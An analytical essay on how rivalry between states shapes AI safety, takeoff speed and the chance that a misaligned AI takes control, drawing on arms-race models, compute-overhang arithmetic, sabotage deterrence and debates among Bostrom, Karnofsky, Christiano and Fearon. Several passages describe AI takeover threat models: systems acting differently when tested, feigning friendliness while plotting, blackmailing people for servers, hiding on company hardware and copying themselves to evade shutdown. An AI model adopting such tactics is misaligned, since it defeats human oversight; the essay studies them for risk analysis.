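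In a race to build AI, a rival may overtake you, the race may lead to war, and humans may lose control of what they have built. Only the third risk is a takeover, but the first makes states willing to accept it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues that officials who see defeat as unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control, much as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than red.

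### Does safety cost speed?

The argument so far assumes that safety comes at the expense of capability. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score, and Roussel and colleagues treat it as reducing capability. A reader in the online discussion *AI arms race* objected that developers have to be safe in some respects to be effective in the real world. This is clearly true of some kinds of safety, since an AI that ignores its users is a bad product and an even worse weapon.

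To test how much this matters, suppose that the first 0.4 of safety in the two-team race doesn't slow a team down, and that the lead is still 0.2. The front-runner can then choose a safety level of 0.6 without being overtaken, even if the laggard drops every precaution. It chooses 0.6 both at full enmity and at e = 0.4, whereas in the original model it chose 0.2 and 0.5 respectively. The risk of disaster is still 40%, but more hostility no longer increases it, because rivalry reduces care only to the extent that care slows a team down.

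It therefore matters more which precautions slow developers down than whether safety work in general does. Developers will fix failures that annoy customers or generals, because those failures lose money or battles. They have much less reason to check whether a system behaves well only while people can correct it, since such a system sells as well as an aligned one. Testing for this is also getting harder. Rendall and colleagues point out that the most advanced systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently. The precautions that slow developers down may thus be the ones that matter most for preventing a takeover.

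Checking AI's work takes people's time, which is limited however cheap the work becomes. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that companies will therefore find it profitable to deploy systems they haven't verified, while others bear much of the harm. They also think the ability to verify could become a company's most lasting competitive advantage. They write about firms in a market, so it is less clear how far their argument applies to a state that cares about national survival.

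Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a better reply from supporters of racing, which is that progress in alignment may depend on progress in AI. Researchers need powerful systems to study, and such systems could eventually do much of the research themselves. If so, slowing AI development would delay a solution to alignment as well as the danger.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that researchers would still have less time with each generation of systems. If development goes twice as fast, each generation is out of date in half the time, so researchers learn less from it. Much safety research also tests whether a system is dangerous, which helps only if someone can then stop development. The first answer assumes that safety research doesn't speed up as much as development. AI that did alignment research could make that assumption false, but only if developers used it for alignment rather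 than for getting ahead, which a race makes less likely.

### How much of the danger governments see

Katzke and Futerman assume well-informed states, and Roussel and colleagues give both states the same view of C. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that governments will take the danger seriously, because superintelligence has never existed and sounds like science fiction. They suggest that this complacency has one benefit, since a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence won't start a war to prevent it. But such a government may underestimate the risk of losing control.

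In the two-team race, a modest error about risk can halve the front-runner's safety. Suppose the lead is 0.2, e = 0.4, and the laggard believes the risk of disaster is four fifths of its true value, whatever precautions anyone takes. The front-runner's safety then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the laggard would have to drop to 0.05 to overtake. The laggard would put the risk of disaster from its own win at 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, so winning is worth 0.24 to it. It puts the front-runner's risk at 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, so losing is worth (1 − e) × 0.40 = 0.24, and it gains nothing by overtaking.

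This calculation uses only the laggard's error. Even a front-runner that understands the danger perfectly ends up with a 75% risk of disaster, because it has to stay ahead of a rival that doesn't. Convincing the front-runner of the danger is therefore not enough if the laggard remains unconvinced.

Greater fear of disaster increases safety. If the laggard values a disaster at −C instead of 0, the same derivation gives the front-runner a safety level of D(1 + C)/e. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, safety rises from 0.2 when C = 0 to 0.4 when C = 1, and it is complete when C = 4. Two bitter enemies could therefore be very careful if the one behind was sufficiently afraid of disaster. This is the best argument that rivalry need not lead to carelessness. But it requires governments to fear their own AI as well, because a government that fears only its rival's AI and trusts its own engineers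 has a strong reason to hurry.

There may also be more than two projects. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most were presumably far behind the leading projects. But if developers disagree about what is safe and several can go ahead, the least cautious one may decide for everyone whether the risk is taken.

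### Can a lead buy safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race in order to be safe. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, the leading country could use part of its lead to work on alignment during the most dangerous period, and could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

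The formula s = D/e partly supports him. At e = 0.4, increasing the lead D from 0.2 to 0.4 would raise the front-runner's safety s from 0.5 to 1. The formula also supports a careful front-runner staying in the race, because if it dropped out, the runner-up would win with whatever safety its own lead over the next team allowed.

But a country that tries to get further ahead may also make its rival more hostile. If its lead grew from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity rose from 0.4 to 0.8 in response, its safety would fall from 0.5 to about 0.38. Racing for a lead makes the world safer only if the lead grows proportionally more than enmity. Nobody has measured either, but gaining a lead quietly seems easier than gaining one while announcing that the loser will be at the winner's mercy.

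The front-runner must also want to use its lead to work on safety, as it always does in the model. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a real government would, and they say that the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI while showing little concern for alignment. They also question whether China would wait quietly while its rival pulled ahead. A lead may also be much smaller than it looks, because rivals may be able to steal the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 would stop the best-equipped state spies. A country planning to use a year's lead for testing could discover that its rival had stolen the model months earlier.

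Rivalry might make AI development more careful in some ways. A government that feared espionage could make companies protect their models, and one that intended to rely on an AI in war could insist on testing whether it obeyed. Better security protects the lead that gives developers time to be careful, although Katzke and Futerman warn that extreme measures could drive away talented researchers. Security against spies doesn't make a system less misaligned, but testing might, if it can catch a system that hides its aims and the government doesn't waive it when the rival seems close. A military project might also be too secret for outside experts to find mistakes that its own staff had missed.

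Even quite hostile states share an interest in safety, because none of them gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They argue that states would have a similar incentive to share solutions to alignment. In the two-team race, a shared solution would let each team achieve more of its safety without losing speed, which would help even at full enmity. But alignment techniques may also make an AI more useful, in which case a government that shared them would be giving its rival a weapon that is more effective as well as safer.

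## Whether rivalry makes AI takeoff faster or slower

Rivalry can speed up takeoff or slow it down. Governments that fear one another may spend heavily on AI, which would speed it up, or they may block and bomb each other's supplies, which would slow it down. If rivalry turned a slow takeoff of five years into a fast one of three months, people would lose most of the time in which they could have acted together.

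Rivalry can also change when human-level AI arrives without changing takeoff speed. Suppose, crudely, that progress depends only on computing power, and that the leading project's computing power doubles every year. Suppose also that human-level AI needs 8 times as much computing power as the project has today, and superintelligence 64 times.

| What rivalry does | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Length of takeoff |
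|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 3 | Year 6 | 3 years |
| Doubles computing power once, now | Year 2 | Year 5 | 3 years |
| Makes it double every eight months | Year 2 | Year 4 | 2 years |
| Destroys half of it now | Year 4 | Year 7 | 3 years |

A one-time gain or loss in AI progress before human-level AI shifts the start and end of takeoff by the same amount, so takeoff lasts just as long. Rivalry changes the speed of takeoff only if it changes the rate of growth or affects progress during takeoff.

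### Money, deregulation and a national project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP and notes that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. If private spending keeps doubling every year, a government that doubled it once would bring human-level AI forward by about a year. The government would make takeoff faster only if it continued to increase spending at a higher rate than companies would have.

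During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development paid American companies and universities for military research. In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that this money helped to create clusters of high-technology invention that lasted until at least the 1970s, and that it shifted American invention towards the fields it supported. This is good evidence that mobilisation can bring a technology forward. It is weaker evidence about takeoff speed, because wartime technologies such as radar and penicillin did not automate the research that improved them, as AI might. A government may also add less by entering an industry that already has plenty of private money than by starting a new one.

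Rivalry also gives governments a reason to deregulate. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race. Quicker permits for data centres and power stations would bring human-level AI forward, and would also speed up takeoff if it depended on building more of them. But the quotation is evidence only of what the administration wants, and faster permitting would have little effect if chips were scarcer than permits.

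A national project could matter more, and its effect on speed depends on when it starts. Suppose five equally large companies pool their computing power, giving one project five times as much as each had alone. If they pool it today, both dates in the table come forward by about 2.3 years and takeoff still lasts three years. If they wait until the day one of them reaches human-level AI, the project jumps from 8 to 40 times today's level and reaches 64 about eight months later, so takeoff lasts eight months instead of three years. Governments seem more likely to take such a drastic step late, once the evidence is hard to ignore, and that is when it would speed up takeoff most.

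No country has tried this with AI, although in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The calculation also leaves out some drawbacks. Companies use many of their chips to serve customers, whom the government would have to cut off, and merging five organisations takes time. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a large share of the researchers an American project would need are Chinese nationals.

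Rivalry affects takeoff speed most directly by encouraging developers to hand AI research over to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion". They imagine 10,000 copies of a first-rate AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. They think a recursion at full speed would be highly likely to end in loss of control, but they expect states to be tempted anyway because whoever goes first might stay ahead for years. Developers could have people check each step, but they might not wait for those checks if they feared falling behind. This argument is based on incentives and isn't supported by a historical case.

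Rivalry could also make takeoff more gradual. If competitors hand research to AI early, when it can do only part of the work, some of the acceleration comes before human-level AI, and automating the rest adds less. If developers were more cautious and kept AI out of AI research until it could do all the work, human-level AI might arrive later and be followed by a more sudden jump in progress.

### Fewer chips and more secrets

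Export controls on chips mainly delay the country that can't buy them. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard tests, so a country with few chips should fall behind. The controls may not change the leading country's pace, or may speed it up slightly, because its companies can buy the chips that its rival can't.

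Export controls can also change what researchers work on. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggests that China may end up working on new AI designs that need less computing power. If one of these designs worked and reached American companies, which have more chips, AI capabilities could jump. The controls would then have delayed China but, years later, made takeoff faster in the United States. This scenario is speculative, but it shows why a chip shortage doesn't necessarily lead to a slow takeoff.

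Splitting the supply chain would slow both sides, because each would have to build factories and train specialists that the other already has. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe the supply chains for the best AI hardware as so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. A blockage before human-level AI would delay its arrival. A later blockage would slow takeoff if takeoff needed new chips.

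Secrecy makes research slower because teams repeat each other's work and mistakes. It also makes progress look more sudden from outside. If a project improves steadily in secret for eighteen months and then reveals its results, its progress will look to a rival like an overnight jump. The actual speed of takeoff is no faster than it would look if the rival had seen each step, but the rival has lost eighteen months in which it could have responded.

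War could do the most damage. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and a war there could stop production of new chips while leaving existing data centres running. Delaney argues that a few nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could wreck power grids and electronics, setting AI back by years. Such losses would delay human-level AI, but their effect on takeoff speed is less clear. If human-level AI arrived while chip factories were still in ruins, it would have little hardware to improve itself with, which could slow takeoff. If it arrived after they had recovered, researchers would have had extra years to find better methods, and takeoff could be faster than without the war.

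### A takeoff without new chips

Hardware shortages would slow takeoff much less if AI could improve mainly through better software. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought distinguish feedback loops through software, chip design and chip production. Better software makes AI better at improving software, and the new version can run immediately on the same chips. The other two loops take longer because factories must first make new chips.

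A software-driven intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which the first loop alone makes progress accelerate. Whether this happens depends on how quickly research gets harder. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that one chip can do. Let r be the number of times it doubles each time total research doubles. To double efficiency once, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the speed of research. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, ten doublings take the following times.

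| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | About 12 years |
| 1 | Equally long | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | About 2 years and 2 months |

None of these cases involves adding chips, so an export ban or a blockade of Taiwan, which stops the supply of new chips, would hardly affect such a takeoff once it had begun. Destroying existing chips would slow it more, but only in proportion to the share destroyed. If a war destroyed half of them at the start, the last case would take about four years and four months, and progress would still accelerate.

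The main objection is that AI research needs experiments, which need chips. If a thousand times as many AI researchers shared the same chips, they would spend much of their time waiting for results. That would effectively lower r, perhaps below 1, and a chip shortage would again matter a great deal. Past data can't easily settle this, because software and computing power have improved together. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously, but they cite work by the philosopher David Thorstad as perhaps among the strongest against it.

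### Compute overhang

Slowing AI down for a while can also make the later rise steeper, because it can create a compute overhang, which is computing power that exists but that developers haven't yet used to train their most advanced systems. Suppose available computing power doubles every year, but governments cap the largest training runs at today's level for two years. When the cap ends, developers can immediately use four times as much computing power. Without the cap, that increase would have come in two doublings, a year apart.

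Suppose that human-level AI needs 1.5 times today's largest run and that a far stronger system needs 3.5 times. With steady growth, developers reach the first after 7 months and the second after about 22. With the hold, they can reach both after 24 months. The hold delays human-level AI by 17 months but the far stronger system by only two, so the 15 months between them disappear.

Rivalry matters because it can end an agreed limit on AI training. Two governments might accept a limit while relations are good, then abandon it in a crisis because each fears the other has already broken it. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* favours a lasting slowdown but warns that a temporary pause might make the period afterwards more explosive, especially if some states had worked on AI in secret. It also says a well-timed pause could help if governments used it to reach a shared understanding of their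 situation.

One objection to the overhang argument is that companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train larger models. If available computing power grew by 40% a year instead of doubling, the step after two years would be about twofold instead of fourfold. Another objection is that developers couldn't immediately make good use of four times the computing power. They normally learn from each generation of models how to train the next, and they would have missed that experience during the hold. On the other hand, if methods became twice as efficient during the hold, the fourfold step would be equivalent to an eightfold increase in computing power.

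Governments could also lift the limit in stages, for example by allowing one doubling every six months. This would remove much of the danger, but it requires governments to keep cooperating after the pause ends, which they won't do if it ended because cooperation failed. The overhang argument is therefore much stronger against a pause that a crisis might break than against one that governments can lift gradually.

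### Slowing AI by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use rivalry to slow AI down. A state has reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone or might lose control of it. They therefore expect states to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and they think the prospect of sabotage will discourage such bids. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine that no state will attack first if it expects a devastating reply.

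A state might begin by spying on a rival's AI project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, then openly attack the cooling or power supply of its data centres. As a last resort, it could fire missiles at the data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. The leading project could build underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would then take three to five times as long. To make the standoff safer, they recommend that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. They expect a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, though they don't intend it to last for decades.

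The clearest example in "Superintelligence Strategy" of what to deter is an intelligence recursion, which would probably begin around human level, so the threat of sabotage mostly targets takeoff speed. But the stalemate could also create a compute overhang. Secretly corrupting a training run leaves intact the chips that a missile would destroy, so milder sabotage would leave more computing power available when the standoff ended.

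Critics doubt that states would know when to attack. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that if states wait for a fully automated AI researcher, they will be reacting at the last possible moment. Progress towards one is gradual, so a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Inspections would help, but states would have to threaten attacks to obtain them, and would need them to know when to carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, make a similar point by contrasting AI progress with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable and visible in time to respond.

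Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves enough time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. The second reply is fairly persuasive, but the first limits the proposal, because the threat of sabotage can slow takeoff only if takeoff would already have been slow enough for a rival to notice and act.

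Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state. Developers who noticed a corrupted training run could go back to a saved version. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. He also describes tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies in a crisis. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and progress slowed but didn't stop.

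A delay may be too little to deter a state that believes it is racing for world dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, who point out that a state loses its programme whether it gives in to the threat or suffers the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a state that kept racing would have to divert money from research to protection.

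The effect on takeoff speed, though, depends on how much sabotage delays progress. If it slowed each side's progress by a third, a two-year takeoff would take three years. The exercises are weak evidence for any such figure, since the players worked from the organisers' assumptions about AI and sabotage. If only one side were sabotaged, the other might also gain a longer lead without the leading project slowing down.

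States might not dare to attack anyway. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by another of the RAND critics, argues that the United States and China would each need nuclear weapons to hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland. Wildeford and Delaney add that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

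Delaney later put numbers on the argument for the case in which the United States leads. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thought it 60% likely that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, 60% likely that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which he describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by six months or more. But by his definitions, the first two steps are enough for a six-month delay, so the chance of that delay is 42%, and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down afterward. Both figures rest on one person's judgement, but 42% is more relevant to whether rivalry slows AI.

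MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other states could see these more easily, and stopping them would delay human-level AI instead of interrupting a takeoff in progress. The world would miss some benefits of advanced AI in the meantime.

### How a fast takeoff could start a war

Takeoff can also cause conflict. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* starts from the political scientist James Fearon's account of why rational states fight even though war destroys things they could have divided between them. One of his explanations is the commitment problem, in which two states both prefer a peaceful bargain but can't trust each other to keep it.

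Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war today, and fighting would leave each of them 10 worse off. If B attacks now, it can expect 50 − 10 = 40. But A is about to have an AI takeoff that will raise its chance of winning to 95%. After that, A could expect 85 from a war, so it would never concede more than 15. B does better by attacking now, although both would prefer an even split. A could promise B half, but once A was far ahead, nobody could make it keep the promise.

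If A's takeoff raised its chance of winning only to 55%, A could expect 45 from a later war and B could expect 35. A settlement that split the gains from avoiding war equally would give B 45, more than the 40 it could expect from attacking now, so B would wait. A slow takeoff makes peace easier even if A ends up as strong as it would after a fast one, because A can make concessions along the way while B can still punish a broken promise. B also has time to catch up.

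Even a short lead can matter in a fast takeoff. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States and questioned whether either country would get far ahead. If AI capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes one country's AI about 1.4 times as capable as the other's, but if it doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly warn that automated research could turn a small gap into an overwhelming advantage.

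States may also go to war by mistake. When technology changes quickly, governments have more secrets about their own strength, and each may believe it would win. Leaders may not understand what the newest systems can do, let alone those expected within the year. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* adds that if new weapons favoured the attacker, the country ahead might strike first to stop its rival from building them.

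*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines when states might use force to stop a rival's AI. According to the newsletter Import AI, RAND's findings present a dilemma, because teaching policymakers how much AI could change the world might also give them a reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over another's apparently harmless computing. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

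Such a war may be more likely in a takeoff lasting months to years than in a faster or slower one, because a rival would have both time to see the danger and a reason to act on it. Delaney points out that if takeoff is too fast, China may not notice in time, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. But a state that expects a very fast takeoff might attack before it starts, because it could not count on having time later. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), an essay collection from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the greatest risks come from this uncertain period before human-level AI or from the race itself.

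*AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that states agree early to share power over AI as well as its benefits, so that no nuclear power sees war as its best option. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States become more resilient and able to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. A country that expects to survive whatever its rival builds has less reason to attack first.

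A war could delay AI by years without making it safer. The essay predicts that a nuclear war would leave many people alive and most technological knowledge intact. The surviving powers would be more fearful and hostile, with stronger reasons to rush towards powerful AI and less patience for caution.

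## Whether human unity could stop an AI with a decisive advantage

The view that human conflict can't matter once an AI is strong enough rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. One misaligned AI gains a decisive advantage.
2. An AI with a decisive advantage can defeat all opposition combined.
3. Unity gives humanity at most its combined strength.
4. Unity therefore doesn't change who wins.

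Premise 2 is true by the definition of a decisive advantage. Premise 3 is also true if "combined strength" includes the benefits of working together, such as what two armies gain by sharing intelligence and supplies. The dispute is about premise 1, which the argument does not support. Anything with a decisive advantage would defeat a united humanity, so whether to worry about AI on these grounds depends on whether an AI will ever have one.

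The AI would also have to use its advantage. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom expects that an AI would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage to put itself in charge.

### Why one AI might become strong enough

Bostrom's case relies on a fast takeoff turning a small lead into a huge one. In some of his historical examples, the leading project was only a few months to a few years ahead of the next. He argues that an accelerating takeoff could make such a lead decisive even if the second project has already begun its own takeoff.

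*Superintelligence 8*, the next part of the same reading group, lists six abilities Bostrom thinks would help an AI take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He calls them superpowers only if they substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so his definition already takes united opposition into account. In his scenario, the AI improves itself, plans in secret while pretending to be friendly, and acts openly only when it is ready. Humans would have no obvious reason to unite during the secret phase, which may be the only time uniting could help.

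Bostrom pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans control of the planet. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a large gain in power, because the much larger increase in brain size and complexity before humans appeared had no such effect. A reader in the same discussion added that people 20,000 years ago had few of our abilities, most of which come from knowledge accumulated since then. This weakens the comparison between humans and other animals, but it isn't very reassuring, since an AI could start with much of what humans have written down.

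Holden Karnofsky argues in his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could win even if it were no smarter than people, because so many copies of it could run. Developing an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level AI appears around 2036 and uses Ajeya Cotra's estimates of the computing power involved. He estimates that whoever developed the AI could then use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on existing hardware.

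If the copies started at 5% to 10% of the number of human workers, they would need roughly four doublings to outnumber them. That would take four years at one doubling a year, or four months at one a month. In the slower case, people would have time to cut off the copies' electricity or stop making chips for them. The argument from numbers therefore works only if growth is fast or people fail to act in the meantime.

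Karnofsky expects the AIs would find somewhere safe from shutdown. They might persuade or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or use a company's servers while making it look as if the servers were doing the company's work. He calls such a place an "AI headquarters" and thinks a modest amount of property could house a huge population of AIs, which could then develop weapons and recruit more helpers. Even if governments noticed, they might hesitate to attack a headquarters that could do serious damage, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

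He also considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so their systems would keep one another in check. He argues that this wouldn't help if the AIs coordinated against humans, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs relative to that of humans. But he assumes that people have built AIs that work together to overthrow humanity, and leaves it to later essays to explain why that would happen. Without that assumption, the comparison of total strength shows much less. As Grace notes, AI could be far more capable than all of humanity without any single AI having a decisive advantage, because different parties might control different copies.

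Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligence would defeat humanity. Rendall and colleagues cite the book when they suggest that people wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Gorillas could never have guessed at rifles, so our failure to imagine how an AI would win is weak evidence that it couldn't. By the same analogy, human unity might not help either, since gorillas could not have saved themselves by uniting against humans.

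But gorillas didn't build humans, and they never had the chance to inspect them or switch them off. Intelligence also needs resources to act on. Even the best chess program can't win if it starts with only a king. The gorilla comparison is more convincing for an AI that already has factories, weapons or many human helpers than for one still running in a single building whose owners can cut the power.

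### Reasons to doubt that it would

In a guest section of Grace's discussion, Paul Christiano points out that new technologies rarely let small groups dominate the world. A small group usually does research more slowly than everyone else combined, so others catch up. He estimates that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Its output would be worth about $10 trillion, which he still considers a modest fraction of the total. A thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. These figures depend heavily on the project's size, since one that started with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain to reach $10 trillion.

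A reader replied that an AI wouldn't have to match the whole economy, because it could concentrate on the world's armies or steal what others produced. Christiano thought it more likely that governments would seize the assets of a company that became too dominant. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, another reader similarly argued that if an AI grew rich by trading shares, the world would close the stock markets before letting one trader own that much. An AI whose power is money depends on people continuing to honour its contracts. Humanity could stop honouring them if it were united, but if it were divided, some country might keep doing business with the AI. An AI with its own weapons would be less vulnerable to such a boycott.

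James Fearon gives the most detailed reasons for doubt, in a chapter of the collection from Perry World House and RAND. He argues that even superintelligence probably wouldn't free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. An attacker would have to destroy them all at once or stop every one fired, and both are extremely hard.

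A disarming attack would require thousands of things to go right without a realistic rehearsal. If it had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, all of them would succeed only 37% of the time. An AI could improve these odds by having several ways to complete each step, but Fearon notes that the defender can also make the task harder by building decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, choosing its plans by tossing coins, or moving its submarines into large lakes. If missile defence became nearly perfect, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country instead. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders and the people who control its weapons.

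He is writing about states that have advanced AI, and says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by themselves. His argument doesn't transfer easily to them. Nuclear weapons deter a government because it has cities to lose, but a misaligned AI has none, and the data centres it runs on may be next to our cities. It might not care about losing some of them if it had copies elsewhere. It also doesn't need to invade if it can achieve its goals through hacking, persuasion or disease.

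Nuclear deterrence could even protect the AI. If a superpower can't safely disarm North Korea, a united humanity might not be able to disarm an AI that had gained control of a similar arsenal. While states are divided, an AI running inside a nuclear power is protected by that country's weapons, at least until the country's government turns against it. Fearon's argument gives some reason to think an AI would struggle to disarm every nuclear power at once, but much less reason to think those powers could stop it from taking control in other ways.

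Fearon's point about production is easier to apply. Even a brilliant weapon design is useless until somebody has built the factories and made thousands of small decisions about how to manufacture and use the weapon. A factory that makes 1,000 drones a day takes nearly three years to make a million, while ten such factories take 100 days. Some of the delays Fearon describes come from people with conflicting interests, and an AI that worked with copies of itself might avoid those. But it would still need machines, materials and electricity, nearly all of which humans would control at first.

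*An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute, says superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" that could break through cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. It quotes a comparison between the only country with superintelligence and the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But as readers of Grace's discussion pointed out, disease and many local allies also helped the Spanish, so the comparison doesn't show that better technology would have been enough.

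Another concern is that attacking may be easier than defending. Rendall and colleagues cite works warning that AI could favour attackers, for instance by making it easier to invent biological weapons. One of these is a 2022 essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* If stopping each dollar's worth of attack costs ten dollars, an AI with a tenth of humanity's resources could match the rest of the world. Fearon guesses that AI would favour the defender in wars over territory, because attackers have to cross open ground, but he is more worried about engineered diseases.

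Both could be right, since they describe different attacks. Against a disease, unity would protect countries more than their combined spending suggests, because a virus released in the least prepared country can spread to all the others. But countries would need to unite early enough to build vaccine factories and outbreak detection systems, since an alliance formed after millions of people had fallen ill would help far less.

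### How unity raises the bar

Even if unity is useless against an AI with a decisive advantage, it can make that advantage harder to gain. Suppose humanity has 100 units of strength in total. When divided, it can use only 40 of them against an AI, because some states stay neutral and others keep their forces aimed at each other, but when united it can use 90. An AI with 60 units would defeat a divided humanity and lose to a united one.

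Whether this AI has a decisive advantage depends on what "all opposition combined" means. If it means the opposition that actually forms, the AI needs a strength of more than 40 while humans are divided. At 60 it has a decisive advantage but would lose it if humans united, so the argument fails. If the phrase means the opposition that could form, the AI needs a strength of more than 90. The argument then works, but premise 1 is much harder to satisfy, and an AI at 60 has only a partial advantage. Under both definitions, whether humans unite decides the outcome when the AI's strength is between 40 and 90.

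How much this matters depends on how strong the AI is likely to become. Suppose we know so little about its peak strength that we treat every doubling between 10 and 10,000 as equally likely.

| AI's peak strength | Against a divided humanity | Against a united humanity | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40 | AI loses | AI loses | 20% |
| 40 to 90 | AI wins | AI loses | 12% |
| 90 to 10,000 | AI wins | AI wins | 68% |

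In this invented example, unity in the final struggle would lower the AI's chance of winning from 80% to 68%. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares would put almost all of the probability in the bottom row, while someone who agrees with Christiano would put more of it in the other two rows. These two people could disagree strongly about whether unity matters while accepting the same argument about what happens once the AI is strong enough.

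If the AI keeps growing, unity only delays its victory. Its strength must double about 1.2 times to go from 40 to 90, which takes 14 months if it doubles every year, five weeks if it doubles every month, and 28 hours if it doubles every day. People could use 14 months to find the AI's data centres and stop its supply of chips, but in 28 hours they might not agree on who was attacking them.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* suggests that dominating the world may take much more power than destroying it, perhaps requiring safety from all present and future attacks. An AI might be able to kill millions of people while its own power stations were still easy targets, so it could threaten humanity but not yet control it. It would then have good reason to fear a united human response, though humans would also have good reason not to provoke it.

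### Uniting early, on the day, or too late

The same AI can be easy or impossible to stop depending on when people unite, meaning when the major governments set aside their conflicts and carry out a common plan. Suppose a company finishes training a misaligned AI on 1 January, its engineers realise it is misaligned on 1 March, and by 1 April it has copied itself to servers around the world.

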